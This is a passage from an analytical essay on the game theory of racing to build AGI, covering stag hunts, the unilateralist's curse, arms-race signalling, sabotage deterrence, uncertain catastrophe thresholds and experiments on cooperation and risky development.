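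Monitoring could help in the early stages. If inspectors can show that a rival is years away from AGI, a leading player has nothing to preempt and can wait until building is worthwhile in itself. But Tan warns that inspections become dangerous near the end. A player who learns that its rival is about to build may rush out an unfinished AI, for the same reason that better-informed teams in *Racing to the Precipice* were less careful. He would therefore combine monitoring with a guaranteed share for the loser, which gives a lagging player something to lose by rushing.

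## Whether restraint holds: trust, numbers and disagreement

Tan's players assume that somebody will build. In practice each side is usually unsure what the other will do, and in a stag hunt that doubt can decide the outcome. When the probability of doom lies between the starting and following thresholds, it is an equilibrium for both players to pass and also for both to build. A player who would prefer to pass if its rival passes still has to estimate how likely the rival is to build.

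Let *q* be that likelihood. Whatever the rival does, building is worth (1 − *p*)*w* − *c* more than passing, before counting any extra risk of doom. That risk costs *pD*, but only if the rival would have passed. So building is better if

(1 − *p*)*w* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*pD*,

which means

*q* > 1 − [(1 − *p*)*w* − *c*]/(*pD*).

In Grace's stag hunt, *p* is 0.5, *w* and *D* are both 10, and *c* is 1. Building is worth 4 units before the extra risk, which reduces the payoff by 5 units if the rival passes. The limit is therefore 1 − 4/5, or 20 per cent, and a player should build if it thinks the rival is more likely than that to build. If *D* is 100, the limit is 92 per cent. The next table gives the limit for other values, with *w* and *c* unchanged.

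| Probability of doom | *D* = 10 | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | Builds regardless | 65% | 96.5% |
| **0.5** | 20% | 92% | 99.2% |
| **0.7** | 71% | 97% | 99.7% |

The size of doom therefore does deter a player who is unsure whether the rival will build. Tan's preemption threshold doesn't depend on it because his comparison sets *q* to 1. If a player puts *p* at 0.5, thinks doom is a thousand times as bad as the cost of building, and wants to build because the others will do it anyway, that player has to be more than 99.2 per cent sure that they will.

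Fear of losing lowers the limit again. Suppose that *D* is 100 and a lone builder still gains 10 units, but a player who passes against a successful builder loses 100, the same as from doom. At a *p* of 0.5, the limit falls from 92 to about 48 per cent. Talk about how terrible a rival's victory would be therefore greatly reduces the distrust needed to make a player build.

### Why slight uncertainty can settle the matter

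A player's guess about its rival should depend on the rival's guess about the player, and so on without end. Risk dominance cuts this short by asking which choice is better at even odds. Setting *q* to a half in the condition above shows that building is risk-dominant if

*p* < (*w* − *c*)/(*w* + *D*/2).

With *w* and *D* both 10, this comes to 0.6. The game is a stag hunt for any *p* between 0.45 and 0.9, so building is risk-dominant between 0.45 and 0.6, and passing is risk-dominant from there to 0.9. If *D* is 100, the game becomes a stag hunt at a *p* of about 0.08, and passing is risk-dominant from 0.15 upwards.

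Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, gave a reason for assuming even odds on the other player's choice. They studied two-player games in which each player sees the true payoffs with a small, separate error. As the errors shrink towards zero, players who repeatedly rule out dominated choices are left with the risk-dominant one.

In Grace's game, suppose that neither player knows *p*, but each has an estimate that is probably within a percentage point of the truth, and each knows this about the other. A player whose estimate is clearly below 0.45 builds whatever the rival does. If a player's estimate is just above 0.45, the rival's is about as likely to be lower as higher, so there is nearly an even chance that the rival will build regardless. At that level of *p*, even a few per cent chance that the rival builds makes building the better choice, so this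 player builds too.

So a player surely builds at slightly higher estimates too, and the same argument then applies to the next estimate up. It stops at 0.6, above which a player would build only if they thought the rival more than 50 per cent likely to build. A matching argument runs down from 0.9, above which everybody passes, and also stops at 0.6. Two players who both estimate *p* at 0.55 will therefore build, although each would prefer that both passed and knows that the other would too.

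The upward argument starts from players whose estimates of *p* are so low that they are sure to build. If both players know that no sensible estimate is below 0.5, neither has to fear that the other is such a player, and mutual passing remains possible at 0.55. So evidence that rules out the lowest estimates could do more for restraint than evidence that makes the average estimate more precise.

### Ten players instead of two

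*Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) analyses stag hunts with any number of players. Each player chooses between a safe option with a fixed payoff and a risky one that pays more as more players choose it. In a suicide race, passing is a harsh version of the risky option, because one builder among ten players does as much damage as nine.

Let *q* be the chance that at least one other player builds. With the payoffs of the example, and with *D* at 10 and *p* at 0.5, the limit on *q* is still 20 per cent. With ten players, *q* reaches that limit when each of the other nine has only a 2.4 per cent chance of building. A player could therefore be 97 per cent sure that each rival will hold back and still do better to build. If *D* is 100, building becomes the better choice only when each of the nine has a 24 per cent chance of building.

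This keeps the prize at 10 units. If a lone builder could take 10 units from each of the nine others, the prize would be 90, and at a *p* of 0.5 every player would build even without distrust.

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended the result about small errors to any number of players and choices, though they found that fine details of the errors can affect which outcome survives. If ten players' errors are independent and drawn from the same distribution, a player whose estimate of *p* is exactly on the dividing line between building and passing is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. Everyone else passes only if this player's estimate is the lowest, a one in ten chance. The dividing line is therefore the point at which building is just worthwhile when *q* is 90 per cent, rather than 50 per cent as with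 two players. With *D* at 10, the line moves from 0.6 for two players to about 0.82 for ten. With *D* at 100, it moves from 0.15 to 0.45.

### When players honestly disagree

Players disagree only mildly when their estimates of the same true risk contain small errors. People who study AI differ about the probability of doom by far more than a percentage point, and large errors are dangerous even when no player fears that another will build.

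Suppose that in a true suicide race each player has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging that building is safe and worthwhile. With five players, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. With 20 players it is 64 per cent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine several people who want only the common good, each of whom can take a step that affects everyone. Each person estimates the value of the step with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would go ahead by mistake about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, at least one would go ahead about half the time. This happens even though no one is selfish or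 biased and the average estimate may be close to the truth, because the step is taken whenever the most optimistic person's estimate is positive.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 and remarked that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits but hadn't.

A player who judges building to be safe can correct for the curse by assuming that all the others will hold back, since only then does the decision affect whether anyone builds. Suppose that, before anyone studies the question, building is equally likely to be safe or deadly, that each player judges correctly 95 per cent of the time, and that players act on their judgments. A player with no rivals who judges building safe can be 95 per cent confident. If one other player has held back, presumably after judging it deadly,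 the two judgments cancel out, and building has an even chance of killing everyone. If four others have held back, the odds are 6,859 to 1 that building is deadly.

If everyone applies this correction, each player's restraint becomes weaker evidence that building is deadly, because some players are holding back only out of caution. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious a group should be when all its members know this. In their example, where the true value of acting is as likely to be positive as negative, a lone person should act on any estimate above 0. Two people should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require one above 1.

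Few people could do that calculation, so *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the original working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), also considers simple norms. If only the tallest person able to act may decide, the curse disappears, because one ordinary judgment replaces the most optimistic of many. Bostrom and his colleagues prefer a norm of deferring to laws, customs and institutions that keep individuals from making such decisions on their own. People who follow this norm can still believe that the group is wrong, as long as they don't act on that belief.

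The 64 per cent figure depends on errors being independent. AI developers read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they may tend to be right or wrong together. If their errors coincided perfectly, the chance that at least one player errs would stay at 5 per cent for any number of players. But people who think AI is safe are more likely to start AI companies, so the error rate among those able to build may be well above the rate among everyone who has considered the question.

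*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without permission has often turned out well, and notes that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. The objection is fair against a general rule of conformity but weaker against restraint in a suicide race, because the historical record includes only mistakes that someone survived.

### Fear of a committed builder

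A player may understand the danger perfectly and still not know what the rival wants. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, asked how much damage this uncertainty can do when almost everyone is peaceful. In their model, each of two players has a cost of building that only that player knows. It includes money and a leader's other priorities, minus any prestige that weapons bring. If only one player builds, the builder gains a small amount, *μ*, and the other loses *d*. Anyone whose cost is below *μ* is a committed builder, who builds whatever the other does. The rest would like both to pass, but would rather build than face a builder unarmed.

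For example, let *d* be 10 and *μ* be 0.09, and let costs range evenly from 0 to 9. One player in a hundred is then a committed builder. If a player expects only committed builders to build, the rival has a 1 per cent chance of building, and building is worthwhile at any cost up to about 0.19. About 2.1 per cent of players have costs that low. Once the player expects all of them to build, the chance rises to 2.1 per cent and building is worthwhile at costs up to 0.30, which includes 3.3 per cent of players. After about 25 rounds of this reasoning everyone builds, although 99 players in every hundred wanted both sides to pass.

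The fear spreads all the way if, for every cost *c*, at least a fraction *c*/*d* of players have costs that low or lower. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It holds in the example because there is always another player only slightly more reluctant than the last one who gave in. If the 99 peaceful players all had costs between 4 and 9, the fear would not spread, since a 1 per cent chance of meeting a committed builder would not justify a cost of 4 or more.

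Risk dominance plays no role here because a player's own cost gives it no information about the rival's, unlike in the game of small errors, where a player can infer something about the rival's payoffs from its own.

They assume that a player's private cost counts equally whether or not the rival builds, and acknowledge that this makes their result less general. In a race with doom, the extra risk counts against building only when the rival would have passed. Suppose that two players have the payoffs of Grace's game, but each has a private estimate of *p* that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and independent of the other's. With *w* and *D* both 10, 45 per cent of players would build even against a rival sure to pass. Fear of them leads others to build, until 68 per cent are building. If *D* is 100, only 8.2 per cent would build against a rival sure to pass, and the share building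 rises only to 8.9 per cent. When doom is worse, fewer players want to build, and the rest are less willing to follow them.

### When talk helps

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, letting the players talk first can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. This is surprising because what they say isn't binding, and every player has a motive to sound peaceful. Even a player who means to build wants the other to pass. If only tough players admitted to being tough, their rivals would arm in response, so none of them would admit it.

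Their solution sorts players into three kinds by how willing they are to build. The very tough, who include the committed builders, say they are doves. Normal players, who have the highest costs and want to pass, also say they are doves. The fairly tough, who care most about matching the other player's choice, say they are hawks. If both players say hawk, both pass, because each has learned that the other is not a committed builder. If one says hawk and the other dove, both build. If both say dove, normal players pass and very tough ones build.

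A fairly tough player who says "hawk" accepts more arms races but always knows what the rival will do next. A normal player who says "dove" risks meeting a liar. When committed builders are rare enough, nearly everyone is normal, and in nearly every conversation both players say "dove" and then pass.

Baliga and Sjöström find historical examples of all three approaches. In 1912 the British sincerely tried to avoid a battleship race with Germany, but Germany took a hard line and the race went ahead. In 1935 Hitler signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, without intending to keep it.

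In Grace's game, trusting a possible Hitler is a better gamble when the stakes are extinction, though it may sound like a worse one. If *p* is 0.5 and *D* is 100, a player who believes a lying rival and passes ends up 4 units worse off than if it had built, because the rival's building creates the risk of doom either way. The loss is 46 units if the player builds because it disbelieves a sincere rival, when it could have passed.

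Communication helps only when players want to match each other's choices. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player builds no matter what it hears, and Baliga and Sjöström say communication is useless in that case. They leave open whether it could help when many players are committed to building.

### Players who do not count doom as a loss

Some people in a position to build might not regard the end of human control as a disaster. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark describes a small "replacement" school, whose members expect humanity to lose control to AI and think this would be good. He names the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who has asked why the smartest should not become powerful, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate technology and says he has no particular allegiance to the "biological substrate". Tegmark predicts that they would lose a global referendum on the subject.

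In the game, someone indifferent to doom has a *D* of zero. With *w* at 10 and *c* at 1, that player builds whenever *p* is below 0.9, whatever the rival does. Someone who welcomes doom has a negative *D*. If being replaced by AI is worth 10 units to a player, building is worth 9 even when doom is certain, as long as nobody else builds. If somebody else will build, the player can get the same result without building and save the 1 unit it takes.

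Such players are committed builders. Evidence that *p* is high normally discourages building, but it encourages them because they hope for doom. Their possible presence also gives players who fear doom a reason to build. In Grace's two-player example, a 20 per cent chance that the rival hopes for doom is enough to make building the better choice. When *D* is 100 for everyone else, the chance has to be 92 per cent.

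### Stopping a rival

A player who faces a determined builder can build, pass or stop the rival from building. The next table compares the value of stopping the rival with the value of building when *w* is 10, *c* is 1, *D* is 100 and the rival is certain to build unless stopped.

| Probability of doom | Value of building too | Value of stopping the rival |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 8 | 19 |
| **0.5** | 4 | 55 |
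| **0.99** | −0.9 | 99.1 |

Someone who expects near-certain doom would give up nothing to join the race but almost everything to prevent it. *D* doesn't cancel here, because stopping the rival removes a risk that would remain if one followed it. Prevention can be worth a lot even when it might fail and might not be needed. For example, if *p* is 0.5, the rival has a 20 per cent chance of building, and an attempt to stop it works half the time, the attempt is worth up to 5.5 units.

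That figure also indicates how dangerous such a player could be. The player would accept a risk of up to 5.5 per cent that an attack would lead to a war as bad as doom, or up to 27.5 per cent if the player were certain that the rival would build. A player who was mistaken about the rival's plans would be running that risk without preventing anything.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use states' willingness to attack as a source of stability. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They model it on mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. The sabotage ranges from covert interference with AI training to physical attacks on data centres. Their argument relies on fear of domination at least as much as on fear of doom. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of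 Superintelligent AI*, which makes the same case, suggests that Vladimir Putin, with little chance of getting the technology first, would not stand by while the United States acquired a monopoly on power.

The threat of sabotage deters a builder only if the sabotage is likely to work. With *p* at 0.2 and *w* and *D* both 10, a lone builder expects to gain 5 units. If sabotage destroys the project in time, the builder loses only the unit it spent, so sabotage must succeed more than five times in six to deter it. If the prize is 100 units, sabotage must succeed nearly 99 per cent of the time. A lower success rate would be enough if the builder also expected heavy retaliation, but the attacker must then be willing to retaliate.

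*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, says that the threat to stop a rival's project isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. That would make it no more credible than the grenade threat in the blackmail game, unless the attacker believes that letting the rival finish would be as bad as nuclear war. The players most convinced that a rival's success would be disastrous can make the threat credibly, but they are also the most likely to act on a false alarm.

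States can also sabotage each other routinely rather than as a deterrent. Root models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the option of striking first makes matters worse. In the simple arms race, by contrast, repetition can allow patient players to keep passing. Deterrence requires each state to leave a restrained rival alone, because a state that will be sabotaged whether or not it bids for dominance gains no safety by holding back.

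Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse also arises in reverse, when any one member of a group can spoil a good project. If 20 states could each sabotage an AI that was in fact safe, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it deadly, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them would sabotage it.

Other proposals try to make states less afraid of a rival's success. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) recommends that the United States become more resilient and better able to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, that nuclear powers would remain vulnerable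 to one another. If so, a state that came second would lose less than advocates of racing suppose. If the strategy works or Fearon is right, a player who passes loses less when a rival builds successfully, so the following threshold is lower. Neither the strategy nor mutual nuclear vulnerability would protect a state from a rival's AI that kills everyone.

### Matching the remedy to the game

What would keep players from building depends on why they would build.

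| Situation | Reason for building | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Suicide race** | Misjudging the danger | Information |
| **Stag hunt** | Doubting the rival | Verification |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Gaining whatever the rival does | Enforcement |
| **Any game with a player who accepts doom** | Not counting the loss | Enforcement |

Information has some effect in a stag hunt too. With *D* at 10, convincing both players that *p* is 0.7 rather than 0.5 raises the distrust they can tolerate from 20 to 71 per cent. But safety research can do harm. If it lowers *p* from 0.5 to 0.4, a stag hunt in which both players were passing becomes a prisoner's dilemma, so both build and expect to lose 5 units each, where before they lost nothing.

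Verification doesn't have to be perfect when there are only two players. Suppose each thinks the other has a 30 per cent chance of building in secret, which is above the 20 per cent limit. If inspectors who would discover a secret project at least 42 per cent of the time find nothing, the chance falls below the limit and passing becomes the better choice. With ten players and the same suspicions, inspectors would have to discover 94 per cent of secret projects. Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, argues that ambiguity about each side's progress invites miscalculation, and that faster development could therefore make the contest more stable. Clearer information about progress would help a player who overestimates its rival, but a player in a stag hunt most needs to know whether the rival intends to finish.

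Enforcement has to outweigh what a player gains by building. In Grace's game with *p* at 0.2, building is worth 5 units more than passing if the rival passes and 7 more if the rival builds. A penalty of more than 5 units makes mutual passing stable, although each player must still trust the other to pass. A penalty of more than 7 makes passing the better choice whatever the rival does. A player who values being replaced by AI highly enough will accept any penalty, so the only way to restrain that player is to withhold the chips, money and staff needed to build.

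## When no one knows which step is fatal, and how people play

In the games so far, building is a single act that the players know is dangerous. AI companies move in smaller steps, many of which make money. In their 2025 book, quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. The first rung pays $10 billion, and each higher rung pays five times as much as the one below it, except the top one. Nobody knows where the top rung is, and if anyone reaches it, the ladder explodes and kills everyone.

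### One climber

Not knowing which step is fatal can be deadly even without competitors. Suppose a ladder has ten steps, each equally likely to be the fatal one. The climber gains 10 units from each safe step and loses 55 at the fatal one. By then the climber has already enjoyed the gains from earlier steps, like the builder who drew a salary before the disaster.

The first step has a 10 per cent chance of being fatal, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 55 = 3.5 units on average. If it turns out to be safe, nine steps remain and the next is fatal with a probability of one in nine. The danger keeps rising in this way:

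| Step | Chance that it is fatal if the climber gets that far | Average value of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10% | 3.5 |
| **2** | 11% | 2.8 |
| **3** | 12.5% | 1.9 |
| **4** | 14% | 0.7 |
| **5** | 17% | −0.8 |
| **6** | 20% | −3.0 |

A careful climber takes four steps and stops. The chance that one of them was fatal is 40 per cent, although each seemed to carry a risk of no more than about 14 per cent when the climber took it. The plan is worth 8 units on average. If the climber had known which step was fatal, it would have stopped just below that step and gained 45 units on average with no risk.

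With *n* steps left, the next one is fatal with probability 1/*n*. The rule behind the table is therefore to take it if 10(*n* − 1), the total payoff from the steps above it, is more than the loss from doom. If that loss is 55 units, the climber stops when six steps are left.

So if the climber can narrow the fatal step down to six candidates or fewer, it stops below all of them and takes no risk. With seven candidates it accepts a 14 per cent chance of reaching the fatal step, with ten a 40 per cent chance, and with twenty a 70 per cent chance. The climber doesn't need to know exactly which step is fatal, but having only a vague idea may not help it much.

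Under the rule, how far a climber goes also depends heavily on how much doom would take away. On the ten-step ladder, a climber who would lose more than 90 units never starts. People who think no benefit from AI could outweigh extinction are in this position, and they would take only steps they were sure were safe. If doom took away 55 units plus everything earned on the way up, the climber would stop after two steps.

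In the parable, the money grows fivefold at each step. The example fits if every fivefold increase is worth the same to the climber, as it might be to someone who is already rich. If the climber values each dollar equally, the rewards grow much faster than the danger. Anyone willing to take the first step would then take the next eight, accepting a 90 per cent chance of doom overall, and would stop only because the tenth step had to be fatal.

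A climber on a ladder of unknown length may not even have that reason to stop. Suppose that each step has a 10 per cent chance of being fatal, however many safe steps came before it. Every step is then worth the same 3.5 units as the first, so a climber who takes one has no reason to refuse the next. The chance of survival drops below half after seven steps and is about 12 per cent after twenty. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "if we can't stop climbing while uncertainty remains, we predictably die."

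### A rival on the same ladder

Now put two players on the fourth step of the ten-step ladder. The fatal step is the same for both, and if either of them reaches it, both lose 55 units. A player who takes a safe step still gains 10. But a player who stops while the other safely goes on loses 10, perhaps because its customers leave. These are the average payoffs from the fifth step:

| | Rival stops | Rival goes on |
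|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 0, 0 | −17.5, −0.8 |
| **Go on** | −0.8, −17.5 | −0.8, −0.8 |

This is a stag hunt. A player would stop here if it were alone on the ladder or sure that its rival would stop. But going on loses less than one unit, while stopping can lose 17.5, so a player should go on if it thinks its rival is more than about 5 per cent likely to go on.

If the players look only one step ahead, this limit rises to 16 per cent at the sixth step, 29 per cent at the seventh and 69 per cent at the ninth, so keeping the race going takes more distrust as the danger grows. But a player who is certain that the rival will continue takes every step up to the ninth, and the chance of doom rises from 40 to 90 per cent. Letting the rival test each step first doesn't help, because the explosion kills both players.

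A rival can also lead a player to start climbing the ladder. If doom means a loss of 200 units, a player alone doesn't start. When a rival would gain from the player staying off, the same player starts if it thinks the rival is more than 38 per cent likely to do so.

None of this happens if both players know which step is fatal. They climb to the step below it, where their incentives become those of a suicide race.

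### Known and unknown thresholds

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, found the same contrast in climate negotiations. Economists usually describe these negotiations as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would like all of them to cut emissions but gains by leaving the cuts to others. Barrett asked what would change if emissions above some threshold set off a catastrophe.

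If every country knows the threshold, and the catastrophe is bad enough compared with the cost of avoiding it, the dilemma disappears. Once countries have together promised just enough cuts to stay below the threshold, any one country that breaks its promise brings the catastrophe on itself too, so keeping the promise is in its own interest. A treaty only has to settle how much each country cuts. Nobody cutting anything is still an equilibrium, though, because no country can prevent the catastrophe alone.

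If nobody knows where the threshold is, a single country's cuts only make the catastrophe slightly less likely. The country pays the full cost of its cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. Barrett found that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten and were not told that the game was about the climate. Each could contribute up to 20 poker chips to the group. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost about €15. Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged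 an amount, but neither was binding.

Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players contribute 15 each. If the last player also contributes 15, they cost €6 and return 75 cents. Otherwise the player loses €15, so contributing is better. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Once the group has reached 100 chips, each additional chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who buys it. With the 5 cents that every chip pays, the player gets back 20 cents on a €1 chip. The group gets back €2, so all ten players would gain if everyone bought more chips, but each player loses money on the ones they buy.

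Ten groups played each of four versions:

| What the players knew beforehand | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold and size of loss** | 8 of 10 | 151 chips |
| **Threshold only** | 10 of 10 | 156 chips |
| **Size of loss only** | 0 of 10 | 77 chips |
| **Neither** | 0 of 10 | 80 chips |

When the threshold was unknown, a computerised spinning wheel set it after the players had contributed. By then 16 of the 20 groups had contributed so little that catastrophe was certain. The other four still had at least an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and all of them lost.

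Players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets for the group than players who did, about 167 chips on average compared with about 150, and pledged slightly more of their own. But more than three-quarters of them contributed less than they had pledged, while 98 per cent of the players who knew the threshold contributed at least as much as they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude from a questionnaire that players who didn't know the threshold used their proposals to get others to contribute.

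The two failures with a known threshold are closer to a suicide race. In both of those groups, one player contributed far less than they had pledged, and everybody lost. Only two of the 200 players who knew the threshold did this, but they caused two of the 20 groups to fail.

### How much uncertainty is too much

Barrett's theory allows for a small amount of uncertainty. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of *R* chips, each chip bought within the range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/*R*. The buyer gains €15/*R* from this, plus 5 cents, which is more than the €1 cost if *R* is below about 15.8. If *R* is larger, a player does better to leave the last chips to someone else.

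*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared five ranges on either side of this line, each with ten groups of ten students. The expected threshold was 150 chips for every range.

| Possible thresholds | Result | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| **150** | 8 of 10 groups avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| **145 to 155** | 4 of 10 were certain to avoid it, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
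| **140 to 160** | No group avoided it | 55% |
| **135 to 165** | No group avoided it | 46% |
| **100 to 200** | One group lowered the chance of catastrophe to 93% | 18% |

The success rate drops sharply between the second and third rows, where the theory predicts it will, even though the range widens by only ten chips. The first and last rows exactly match the corresponding results from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups rather than an independent repetition. The three middle rows are new.

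Barrett and Dannenberg's lesson is discouraging for scientists who hope that early warnings will spur governments to act, because a warning has to bring the uncertainty below the line. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 would not be enough. They suggest that governments use other means to make cooperation worthwhile, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

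But the line depends on what the players stand to lose. By the same formula, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would be enough to make full cooperation an equilibrium even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. The lone climber followed a similar rule, and kept further away from a wide range of possible fatal steps when doom was worse. These experiments show what people do when keeping their own money is worth more to them than a small reduction in a shared risk, so they don't imply that people would be as careless about an uncertain threshold for extinction.

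The game is much like the ladder, because a player who keeps a chip gains something and moves the whole group closer to a disaster whose location is unknown. One difference is that other players can make up for a missing chip, but nobody in a suicide race can make up for someone else's building.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports earlier evidence that groups cooperate more when they face a threshold at an unknown point than when they face none. Telling AI developers that some unknown step will be fatal might therefore slow them down, though not necessarily enough to keep them from taking it.

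A known threshold doesn't guarantee success either. Barrett discusses an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which six players each received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund didn't reach €120, each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they had left. By paying €2 every round, all six could have kept €20. If they had all paid nothing, each would have kept €4 on average. Five of the ten groups missed the target.

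Barrett thinks this was almost surely because the players could not communicate. He calculates that a treaty would have solved the problem, because anyone who left it would have been worse off. If one player dropped out, the other five could contribute €84 between them and leave the dropout to supply the missing €36. The dropout would end up with €4 instead of €20. This punishment works because the dropout can still prevent the catastrophe, whereas a player who has already built in a suicide race cannot.

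### The least careful player

In some games the least careful player decides the result for everyone. Economists call them weak-link games, and a common example is a production line that moves at the speed of its slowest worker. Suppose each player chooses a level of care from 1 to 7 and receives twice the lowest level that anyone chose, minus their own level. Each player gets 7 if everyone chooses 7 and 1 if everyone chooses 1, but someone who chooses 7 while another player chooses 1 gets −5.

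Each of the seven levels is a Nash equilibrium if everyone chooses it, since a player who goes higher wastes effort and one who goes lower reduces everyone's payoff. Everyone is best off at 7, but reaching it takes a lot of trust. If the other players will each choose either 7 or 1, a player with one partner should choose 7 when the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to choose it. A player with nine partners must be about 93 per cent sure that each of them will choose 7.

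van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied how people play games of this kind, and their results became a standard example of coordination failure. Large groups slid towards the lowest level of effort, even though every player would have earned more if all had chosen the highest. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, points out that the traditional refinements of Nash equilibrium do not explain this. Selten's test, for instance, would not rule out any of the seven levels in the example, because a player who switches alone always loses by it. Crawford attributes the pattern to players' uncertainty about what the others will do. Economists still disagree about how common such failures are.

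In the weak-link game, being careful requires a large sacrifice, which is wasted if anyone else is careless. A player who passes in Grace's suicide race gives up nothing, so the weak-link experiments are better evidence about the version in which builders gain something before the disaster.

### An AI race in which only the winner can be ruined

The players in these experiments faced a shared disaster but had no rival to beat. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, paired them as rivals and asked each to run a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 people.

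In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, so nobody knew how long it would be. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe development also paid more each round, though these payments were at most 2.4 points.

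A winner who had developed unsafely could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who was unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of a setback. Tied players each faced the same risk to their own earnings. A loser never suffered a setback, and one player's setback did not affect the other.

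From the second round onwards, players chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time at both the 60 and 90 per cent levels, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90. At 10 per cent, a level the researchers added later, the figure was 64 per cent. A separate test of how willing each person was to gamble did not predict their choices in the race.

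The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. In one of the paper's statistical models, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it as after the rival had played safe. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. If both players had just played safe, each additional step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant in the fullest model, and not significant when that model left out the player's opening choice. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates suggest that those further ahead took slightly more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against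 reading them as cause and effect. Their results are consistent with a fear of falling behind, but a new experiment would have to confirm that explanation.

They also calculated what self-interested players would do if each had to be either safe or unsafe throughout a race of average length:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − risk) | 68 × (1 − risk) |

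The table gives one player's expected points, and "risk" means the maximum risk. Unsafe development gives more expected points than safe development until the risk reaches 51.5 per cent if the rival is safe, or 92.1 per cent if the rival is unsafe. As in the one-shot game, these are the thresholds for starting and for following. Below 51.5 per cent, only mutual unsafe play is stable. Between the two thresholds, mutual safe play is also stable, and above 92.1 per cent it is the only stable outcome.

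The ranges change if players can respond to each other. Someone who is unsafe once and then copies the rival's previous move beats an always-safe player by half a step, with very little risk. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels in the experiment. At the 90 per cent risk level, the only equilibrium strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival, so two players who used it would never be unsafe. Real players were unsafe more than half the time. The version of the model that best fits their behaviour assumes that people respond only weakly to payoffs and often try something at random.

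At the highest risk, this model also rewards a player for staying half a step behind an unsafe rival, because the loser is certain to keep its small earnings. In a suicide race, coming second gives no protection, because anyone who builds destroys everyone's payoff. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people compete when they risk only their own earnings. It doesn't show how they would behave if their risks could ruin someone else too, and some might be more careful for the other person's sake.

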